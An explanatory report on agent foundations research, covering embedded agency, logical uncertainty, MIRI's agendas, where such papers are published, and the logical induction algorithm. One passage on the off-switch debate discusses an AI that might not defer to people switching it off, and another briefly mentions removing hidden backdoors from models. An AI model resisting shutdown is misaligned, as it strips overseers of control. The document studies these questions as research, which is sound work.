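# The Absence of Agent Foundations Research from Machine Learning Venues

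## What agent foundations research is and how it began

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for an agent to reason and decide well. Most people who work on it want to help align powerful AI, which means ensuring that systems more capable than humans reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes the field as an attempt to formalise concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation, which so far have little settled theory. Researchers use tools from probability theory, mathematical logic and the philosophy of choice, and their theorems usually concern idealised reasoners rather than existing programs.

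Very little of this work appears at the large machine learning conferences, even though the researchers who attend them build the systems that worry agent foundations researchers. Philosophers, logicians, theoretical computer scientists and readers of a few online forums have seen far more of it than machine learning researchers have.

### Agents, priors and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. For example, a delivery robot might have to reach a house across a river, either by a bridge that may be closed or by a long road that is always open. The robot's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it observes anything, gives the bridge a 0.8 chance of being open. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it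 is: 10 for a quick crossing, 7 for the long road, and 0 for getting stuck at a closed bridge.

The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a, w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be. The bridge scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the road scores 7, so the robot should take the bridge. Now suppose the turning has a warning light that is on 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. If the light is on, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) lowers the probability that the bridge is open to about 0.31. The bridge then scores about 3.1, which is less than the road's 7. If the light is off, the bridge scores about 9.7. The best policy is therefore to take the road if the light is on and the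 bridge if it is off.

Economists, statisticians and AI researchers all rely on versions of this recipe, but its assumptions are easy to miss. It assumes that the robot has a complete list of the ways the world might be, including the true one, and that the robot immediately works out everything that follows from what it knows. It also treats the robot's choice as an input from outside, as though the robot were not part of the world.

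### A player outside the game and a robot inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why these assumptions fail for real machines. Both authors then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that did most of the early research in the field. The first character, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head in full, and he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach him.

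Emmy is a robot who is part of her own world, and her first difficulty is choosing an action. The standard theory picks actions by *arg max*, an operation that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. Alexei has such a function, but for Emmy, which action she takes is just another fact about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take the bridge, the probability of her taking it is zero. The usual formula for how likely an outcome is, given an action, divides by the probability of that action, so it gives 0/0. Her world may also contain copies of her, or people who can predict her, which makes it unclear how much of what happens counts as her choice.

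Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one accurate and detailed model of it, whereas Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of such models and discards the ones that the evidence contradicts. She can rewrite herself, so she needs some reason to be confident that the rewritten Emmy will still want what she wants. Finally, she is made of parts that can work against each other. If she sets a subroutine to making money as a step towards some larger aim, it may produce plans that make money but prevent her from achieving that aim.

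AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent that considers every computable environment, is a good formal model of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. They call agents like Emmy embedded agents, meaning that they are physically part of the environment they model and act on, and smaller than it.

Nobody disputes that every actual machine is embedded in this sense, but people disagree about how much it matters. Engineers routinely treat machines as if they stood outside their surroundings, and a delivery robot can do its job even though its map leaves out its own processor. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the approximation is especially likely to break down as systems become smarter, but they offer little argument for this, and they explicitly leave aside the longer debate about which conceptual insights AI needs.

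### Four research problems

Most work in the field addresses one of four problems set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the research agenda that gave the field its name.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what one already knows, but which one has not had time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one chute in and two chutes out, containing a complicated contraption that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which contraption is in the box, but not the uncertainty of a person who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Nearly all practical reasoning involves this second kind of uncertainty, including any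 attempt to predict what a piece of software will do. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to specify which probabilities are reasonable in such cases and how they should change when the reasoner has only thought for longer.

A system is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change its own goals or way of reasoning even if it could. This stability is hardest to ensure when an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could foresee every move, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. The obvious ground is that the successor reasons in the same way as the agent and that this way of reasoning is sound, but results in mathematical logic make that inference difficult to justify.

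Decision theory becomes difficult when others can copy or predict the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself and treats the copy's move as fixed, betrayal looks best. But the copy logically must make the same move, even though neither program can physically influence the other. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should count as a copy, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the agent's choice only 98% of the time. Decisions whose outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision procedure are called Newcomb-like problems.

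The remaining problem concerns agents that are smaller than their world. If the truth is too large to be among an agent's hypotheses, it is unclear what learning well means. It can also be hard to connect a goal to the agent's model of the world. Suppose somebody asks a machine to make as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the machine's model is written in terms of quantum physics, the machine needs a way to identify atoms in that model before it can apply the goal.

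### What the work is for

Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. None of these problems requires a program that anyone could run, and Soares wrote that solutions were never meant to tell developers directly how to build an aligned system. He illustrated deconfusion with infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were about as confused as a ten-year-old about what happens when one adds eight to infinity, but students today are not, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on.

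The more technical version of the argument uses chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that without the idea of it, one could hardly justify confidence in a practical shortcut, because one could not state precisely what the shortcut approximates. They want that kind of foundation for intelligence in general, so that people have better reasons to trust an advanced system than its good behaviour in tests.

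The analogy explains well what a theory would be good for, but it does less to show that the theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein grant that applications have often preceded theory, but they argue that where mistakes can kill people, certain insights should come before the machine. They also accept that work begun so early may turn out to be irrelevant. Demski and Garrabrant tie the field even less closely to applications. They compare it to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They say openly that in most cases they do not try to connect a research problem to a particular way an AI system might fail, which leaves outsiders with little to test.

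### MIRI and its agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

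Full-time research on agent foundations dates from 2013. MIRI had just dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, and handed its annual summit and rationality courses to other organisations. It now did "one thing: research" (MIRI, 2013). It gave priority to mathematics, and machine learning hardly figured in its plans. This was partly because it hoped to attract academic mathematicians, who could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing anyone's opinions about the future of AI. MIRI was pleased that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its drafts within hours of its appearing online.

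The 2014 agenda moved the research still further from the machine learning conferences. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to leave to future AI systems, and "uncrowded", meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community already worked on it. Choosing problems this way leaves little overlap with machine learning conferences, whether or not the problems are good. The four problems made up the part of the agenda on "highly reliable agent designs", and critics and defenders later argued about the work under that name. Other parts dealt with agents that tolerate their programmers' errors and with how a machine could learn what people value.

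In 2016 MIRI tried to work closer to machine learning and assigned half of its research team to a second programme (MIRI, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight topics for this programme, including how a learning system could notice that its training data leave a case ambiguous and how it could pursue a goal with few side effects. To distinguish the two programmes, MIRI gave its 2014 agenda, until then called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a new title that included the phrase "agent foundations". According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the second agenda, the machine learning agenda was for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops from existing techniques, while the agent foundations agenda made no assumptions about when or how advanced AI would arrive and started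 from the problems that researchers understood least.

*Embedded Agency* followed in 2018, at first as online posts and a hand-drawn version, and presented the 2014 problems as parts of a single puzzle. By then MIRI had moved its main effort to new projects that involved writing software, and it kept their details private. According to Bourgon, Soares judged in December 2020 that this effort had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) reports that it scaled back its alignment research that winter and the following year. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

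The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced quickly and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's work and did not say that its questions had been the wrong ones. Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski reported that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and invited readers to fund his research directly. Duleba (2026), a former member of staff, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that alignment research never stopped at MIRI but is a much smaller part of its work than it used to be.

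### The conferences, and two readings of the gap

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at annual conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences use journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). These and two journals, JMLR and TMLR, are the field's central venues. Referees review complete papers and reject most of them, and an accepted paper counts in hiring and promotion much as a journal article does in other fields. Publication also brings an idea to the people who train AI systems. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists more than 130 accepted papers from Google alone for the July 2026 conference in Seoul.

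Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme that select their own papers, usually less strictly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by its governance team at an ICML workshop in Seoul, including one that won a best paper award. They cover topics such as how states could verify the use of AI chips and whether training spread over many sites would defeat regulation, but none is about agent foundations.

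The gap may mean that agent foundations research is irrelevant to existing systems. Machine learning researchers train neural networks, while agent foundations researchers prove theorems about ideal reasoners. On this reading, if the theorems helped anyone predict or repair a network, somebody would have submitted a paper showing it by now. Networks have also become very capable without any agreed theory of logical uncertainty or of choice among copies. This is weaker evidence of irrelevance than it looks, because Soares and Fallenstein expected it. They warned that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to reach superintelligence, and doubted only that anyone could then align the result.

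On the other reading, machine learning overlooks important problems because its conferences reward progress that authors can demonstrate on the systems they have. Problems that become serious only once a system can model itself, its makers and its own copies will seem pointless to study until late in AI's development. MIRI took roughly this view in a 2016 fundraising post, where it was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new approaches more principled than the machine learning of the time.

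Under both readings, we would expect few agent foundations papers at these venues, so counting papers cannot show which is right. It matters more whether machine learning researchers have encountered the same problems under other names, and whether the academics who reviewed MIRI's work for a funder in 2016 criticized its substance or only its distance from practice. The hardest test is whether results about ideal reasoners imply anything about a trained network.

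## Where the work is published and how little of it is at machine learning conferences

Nobody keeps a register of agent foundations papers, so any count has to start from a list made for another purpose. The most useful recent one is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by Arb Research, a research consultancy. It sorts public work on AI safety from the twelve months to the end of November 2025 into agendas, meaning groups of papers and people with similar methods or aims. It has about 800 links to work ranging from conference papers to forum posts.

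### The 2025 count

The review's *Methodology* page sets out the search rules. Arb Research collected every paper on arXiv (the server where researchers post papers before, or instead of, publishing them formally) with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. It added all posts on the Alignment Forum and all posts about AI on LessWrong, the two websites where most discussion of agent foundations takes place. A language model first narrowed down more than 3,000 candidate links, cautiously, and the team checked and reclassified the remaining ones by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, which is why it calls the review "shallow".

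| Research agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |

Tiling agents are agents that build successors with the same goals, which then do the same. The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of agents based on learning theory, the study of how well a learner is guaranteed to perform. The last two rows, included for comparison, concern trained neural networks. In sparse coding, researchers try to split the activity inside a network into components that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Reverse engineering means trying to work out which algorithm a network is running.

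The three theoretical agendas have 20 outputs between them, or about 2.5% of the links in the review. Sparse coding alone has more than twice as many. Much of this difference is simply headcount. Three full-time researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda account for six outputs, while 50 to 100 people account for the 44 on sparse coding, so the theorists do not seem to be unusually slow. (One of the six is only an index page on LessWrong, which makes the comparison rough.)

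These totals mix forum posts with refereed papers, and the gap widens when publication venue is considered. At least nine of the ten agent foundations outputs were outside the machine learning venues when Arb Research compiled its list. Six are forum posts, including a report on a research fellowship and an essay on what the alignment problem is. Two are preprints. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) addresses a problem about agents that must predict one another. In the other preprint, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study how AIXI fails as an embedded agent. The ninth output is a philosophy article.

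None of the four outputs on tiling agents is a machine learning paper either. The learning-theoretic agenda comes closest, with two of its six outputs published at COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory. COLT is the main meeting for the mathematical theory of machine learning and is far smaller than NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) both appeared there. Altogether, at least 18 of the 20 outputs were outside the central venues. The sparse coding list, by contrast, includes papers such as *Do I Know This Entity?* by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, at ICLR 2025, and *SAEBench* by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, at ICML 2025.

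The search rules can skew these figures in either direction. Arb Research went through every post on the forums but found papers mainly by searching for safety phrases and familiar names, so it could easily miss a logic paper that never mentions AI safety and whose author is not among the 120. That would make the field look more dependent on forums than it is. But the team also admits that it mostly captures work that has already been written up, and a good deal of agent foundations research never is. *Ambiguous Online Learning* was still a preprint when it entered the list and reached COLT only the following summer, so other preprints may yet appear at a conference.

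The review also contains plain mistakes. One entry on an unrelated agenda went online with three titles that matched no public paper, although the links worked. These problems could not turn 20 outputs into 200, but they make a difference of two or three papers meaningless.

### What philosophers, logicians and theorists will publish

The work that does reach a refereed venue is scattered over several disciplines, and each discipline's referees ask for something different.

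Philosophy journals publish arguments about what it is rational to do or believe, and referees test them against imagined cases. The *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares defend a decision theory designed for agents that others can predict. A philosopher can assume a perfect predictor and need not explain how to build one, give an algorithm, or say how long a computation would take. A machine learning referee would probably want at least one of the three.

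The ninth item on Arb Research's list shows how this can split a debate between two audiences. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented *The Off-Switch Game* at IJCAI, a large general AI conference. The paper models a machine that always lets people switch it off, because it is uncertain what they want and treats their decision as information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) replies that the machine might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it values learning but is not certain to learn what people actually prefer. The reply appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, which few AI researchers read.

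Logicians want theorems about formal systems, with complete proofs. Andrew Critch published a theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* that extends Löb's theorem, a classic result on how far a formal system can trust its own proofs, to reasoners that can only search for proofs up to a certain length. Papers at ITP, the conference on interactive theorem proving, usually contribute software or a computer-checked proof. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, does this by extending a proof assistant so that it can reason about what it has itself proved. LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction, published a paper by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the devices. Referees at these venues need a theorem to be correct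 and new, but are little concerned with whether any real agent satisfies its assumptions, which is the main question for alignment.

The best-known results appeared at two conferences where computer science overlaps with neighbouring fields. UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, published a paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on the grain of truth problem, which is to find priors under which agents that reason about one another each assign positive probability to the others' actual behaviour. TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge for economists, logicians and computer scientists, published a short version of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. This version was titled *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, after the logicians' term for the problem. It omits most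 of the theory in the full preprint, which is more than a hundred pages long.

Learning theorists look for bounds on how many mistakes a learner will make, or how much worse it will do than the best strategy available. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, the learner may give several answers at once. Kosoy shows that over *N* rounds the number of mistakes must either stay roughly constant, grow roughly as the square root of *N*, or grow in proportion to *N*, depending on two measures of how rich the set of hypotheses is. COLT referees accept results of this kind without experiments or a practical algorithm, and Appel and Kosoy state that they do not address computational efficiency. Neither COLT abstract mentions alignment, so a reader who did not already know Kosoy's agenda would see only two technical contributions to learning theory.

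A large amount of the work is never refereed. *Embedded Agency* is a preprint and a series of forum posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, the fullest statement of the theory behind the Damascus paper, is a preprint, and Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* is a technical report that MIRI issued itself. An author can post a half-finished definition on a forum and have specialists criticise it the same day, which no journal offers. But nobody has to check the proofs, and a search of the machine learning literature will not find the post.

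Some of this work would be hard to place anywhere. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, starts from the textbook pictures of science and math, in which scientists look for a theory that explains observations and predicts new ones, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not match anything real. Agent foundations researchers also prove theorems, but they care whether their axioms describe real agents and have few observations to check them against. A good paper whose main contribution is a better definition of "agent" may therefore not meet the standards of either field.

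### Fifteen works and where they appeared

A few papers have appeared at the central venues. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse analysed how ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, behaves when the environment can predict the program's policy. Elliot Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent that can cope with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses between options when even the probabilities of the outcomes are not fixed.

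| Year | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* | MIRI technical report |
| 2015 | Fallenstein and Kumar, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | ITP |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, *Reflective Oracles* | LORI |
| 2016 | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | UAI |
| 2017 | Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction (short version) | TARK; full preprint in 2016 |
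| 2017 | Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory* | Preprint |
| 2019 | Critch on Löb's theorem for bounded reasoners | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* |
| 2019 | Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* | Preprint; forum posts in 2018 |
| 2020 | Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus* | *Journal of Philosophy* |
| 2021 | Bell and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* | **NeurIPS** |
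| 2023 | Catt and colleagues, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* | **NeurIPS** |
| 2024 | Richens and Everitt, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* | **ICLR** |
| 2025 | Kosoy, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | **JMLR** |
| 2025 | Appel and Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | COLT |
| 2025 | Neth, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* | *Philosophical Studies* (forthcoming in 2025) |

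Bold type marks the central machine learning venues. Four of the fifteen works in the table appeared at one, but that proportion overstates how often this work is published there, because the table includes those four as exceptions. The nine works up to 2020 include most of the results that people in the field still build on, and none of them appeared at a central venue. The four exceptions all date from 2021 or later, and researchers at Google DeepMind wrote two of them.

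All four exceptions are largely theoretical, so the large conferences do accept theoretical work. Each also deals with something that machine learning researchers already study, such as a standard family of algorithms or the choice between uncertain options. Papers that study one of MIRI's problems for its own sake are much harder to find at these venues.

The two literatures have some contact, but very few people are involved. In their work on the grain of truth problem, Wyeth and colleagues cite both the 2016 UAI paper and the NeurIPS paper by Catt and colleagues, and they thank Fallenstein for comments.

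### How small the field is

The field has had its own conference series for a few years. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for the third meeting, a five-day event for about 35 participants at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026. The programme ranged from decision theory and logical induction to causality and bounded optimality, the study of the best possible program for a machine with limited computing power. Iliad also runs a larger annual meeting on the mathematics of alignment. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* gives a planned attendance of 150 to 200 for the August 2026 meeting in Berkeley, but agent foundations was only one of several topics there, alongside theories of how neural networks learn and methods for supervising AI through debate. The 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, drew more than 100 people, and Iliad set up proceedings for it,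 so the field now has a small publication outlet of its own.

NeurIPS received about 20,000 submissions in 2025 and, according to Raffel (2026) in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, around 40,000 in 2026. If researchers had submitted all 20 outputs in Arb Research's three theoretical agendas as papers to NeurIPS 2025, they would have supplied about one submission in a thousand. NeurIPS accepts about one paper in four, so they might have had five accepted.

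Visitors to the poster hall would not have noticed five papers among thousands. Much of the apparent absence therefore comes from the field's small size, and it would remain even if every theorist wrote for machine learning referees and the referees had no prejudice against them. But size does not explain all of it. Sparse coding researchers do publish at these conferences, even though their field would have supplied only about two submissions in a thousand by the same estimate. The theorists' five papers are also mostly hypothetical, because most of the 20 outputs are posts never meant for a conference.

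The proportion is shrinking in any case. NeurIPS submissions doubled in a single year, which Raffel attributes partly to AI systems that help with research or carry it out. The same 20 outputs would have been one in two thousand submissions at NeurIPS 2026. A field can therefore become less visible at these conferences without producing less work.

### Why searching for the word "agent" does not work

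Searching conference programmes for the word "agent" would be a poor way to check such figures, because the word has two common meanings in machine learning that have little to do with agent foundations. In reinforcement learning, an agent is any program that learns by acting and receiving rewards, including one that plays a simple video game. More recently, researchers have used the word for language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A keyword search would count thousands of unrelated papers, including every paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* (2025), which open with one on profiling people's personalities by prompting a language model.

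The search would also miss papers that belong in the count. The two COLT abstracts discuss learners, models and hypotheses, and neither contains the word "agent". They also don't contain "AI safety" or "AI alignment", which Arb Research searched for. Those papers are easy to recognise as part of the learning-theoretic agenda only because people know who Kosoy is. Searching for "agent foundations" would be more precise but would find even fewer papers, since the name belongs to a research community and authors have little reason to use it in a paper for logicians or statisticians.

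A reliable count therefore requires somebody to read the papers and judge which ones address the field's problems, and reasonable people will judge differently.

### Where the field ends

MIRI used the name "agent foundations" for work on its 2014 agenda and on *Embedded Agency*. Arb Research uses the name more broadly, including for work on abstractions and concepts, but gives separate entries to some subjects that MIRI treated as central. Tiling agents, which grew directly out of MIRI's work on reflective stability, have their own heading. Arb lists a set of test questions on Newcomb-like problems by Oesterheld and colleagues under tools for aligning several AI systems with one another. Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on logical induction, is an author of a paper listed under natural abstractions, an agenda about how different minds come to form the same concepts.

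The total depends heavily on which of these headings one includes. Agent foundations and tiling agents together have 14 outputs, and adding the learning-theoretic agenda brings the figure to 20. All nine agendas that the review groups under "Theory" have 65, or about 8% of the links. This larger group includes cryptographers' work on removing hidden backdoors from models and a study of how well a standard training method captures diverse human values. It also includes a paper from ICML 2024, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which argues that different neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The field therefore has papers at the central venues if it is defined broadly enough, but many of their authors would not call their work agent foundations.

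The entries also overlap. Arb Research lets an item appear under several agendas, and three of them list the same paper on how debate between AI systems could support a safety argument. Adding up agendas therefore counts some work more than once. The review also cannot show a trend yet. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and later 800, but the team attributes the last increase partly to a more thorough search, and it reorganised the categories between editions.

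How the field is defined also affects how much of its work appears at conferences. In *Methodology*, the team explains that what holds an agenda together may be similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The sociological part is large for agent foundations, since many of the people in the entry know one another, share funders and write on the same two websites. Defining the field by that community therefore partly builds in the finding that its work appears on those websites. Richens and Everitt's theorem addresses what an agent must know about its world in order to act well in it, which agent foundations researchers have asked for years. Their ICLR paper counts as agent foundations if the field is defined by its questions, but as ordinary machine learning theory by two Google DeepMind employees if it is defined by its community.

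## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements

Mathematicians often grow more confident in a statement long before anyone proves it. For example, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. This falls short of the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, but it looks like evidence for it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) asks how much more confident Zhang's proof should make us. Ordinary probability theory cannot answer this question because it involves logical uncertainty. Machine learning researchers now face a similar problem in practice, because mathematicians who work with a language model want to know how far to trust its confidence about an open conjecture.

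### Why a coherent reasoner must know every theorem

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the standard axioms of probability, which require that if statement *A* implies statement *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Let *B* be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, *B* follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of those axioms must also be certain of *B*. If the digit is anything else, the reasoner must give *B* a probability of 0. The reasoner must likewise be certain of every other theorem, however long its proof, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience. Faster computers would not make this achievable, because no program can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether it has a proof.

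A sensible person who has not computed a far-off digit of π gives it a 1/10 chance of being a 7. The digit is already fixed, but 1/10 is clearly a better answer than 1/2. Suppose someone sells tickets on a thousand such digits, each paying $1 if its digit is a 7. At 10 cents a ticket, buyers roughly break even, provided the digits are as patternless as they look. At 50 cents, which would be a fair price if the chance were 1/2, buyers pay $500 and get back about $100. Anyone who then computes a digit should move from 1/10 to 0 or 1, even though they have observed nothing new about the world. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this change, because it applies only to changes prompted by observations.

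The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that *B* need not be as probable as *A* until the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*. This removes the contradiction but leaves open which probabilities are reasonable before the reasoner has found a proof.

The classic argument for coherence also demands too much. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee a loss, and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that rational people cannot fall victim to one. But Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the other person lacks. Somebody who has secretly computed the digit of π can take money from anyone who bets at 1/10, and it would be odd to call the victim irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book but limit how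 much computing the bookmaker may do.

### Probabilities as prices

The set-up begins with a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day *n*, meaning the *n*th stage of the computation, it might for instance publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to make good judgments about statements before they appear on this list.

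The reasoner assigns probabilities by setting a price between $0 and $1 for every statement each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%.

Traders are programs that bet against these prices. Each day, a trader issues an order to buy some shares and sell others, and the order may depend on all prices up to that day. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order.

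The continuity rule deals with statements about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price from 50 cents up, no price would stop it from trading. A continuous trader must shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

On any given day, the published list rules out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to statements and leaves others open. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment that is still open. The trader exploits the market if the values

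$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ still open on day } n \right\}$$

have a floor but no ceiling. Here $T_i$ is the trade on day *i*, including the cash spent or received, and $\mathbb{W}$ is one assignment of truth values. In other words, the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and gains 50 cents every day afterward, without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that will never be settled. Suppose there are two such statements, priced at 20 and 30 cents, and a proof that at least one of them is true. Ten shares in each cost $5, and once the proof is on the list, the twenty shares are together worth at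 least $10.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader who must compute a very distant digit of π before betting on it is too slow to count as efficient, so 10 cents can be a safe price for a contract that pays $1 if that digit is 7.

### How the algorithm finds such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has two main parts, one that defeats any single trader and one that merges all efficient traders into a single trader.

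Suppose first that there is only one trader, with order rule $T_n$ for day *n*. Starting from any list of prices *V*, the algorithm can adjust the price of each statement φ by the number of shares the trader would buy or sell at those prices, while keeping it between 0 and 1:

$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_n(V)[\varphi])\bigr)$$

This adjustment is continuous because the trader's rule is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a many-dimensional cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At such a point, the trader buys only statements that cost $1 and sells only statements that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit whatever turns out to be true. A program may not be able to find the point exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader's largest possible gain on day *n* is at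 most $2^{-n}$ dollars. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

The second part builds a "trading firm" out of all efficient traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a time limit, and lets the *k*-th trader start on day *k*. It runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget *b*, shrinking the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than *b*, and gives that copy a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can ever lose is therefore

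$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} b\, 2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars.}$$

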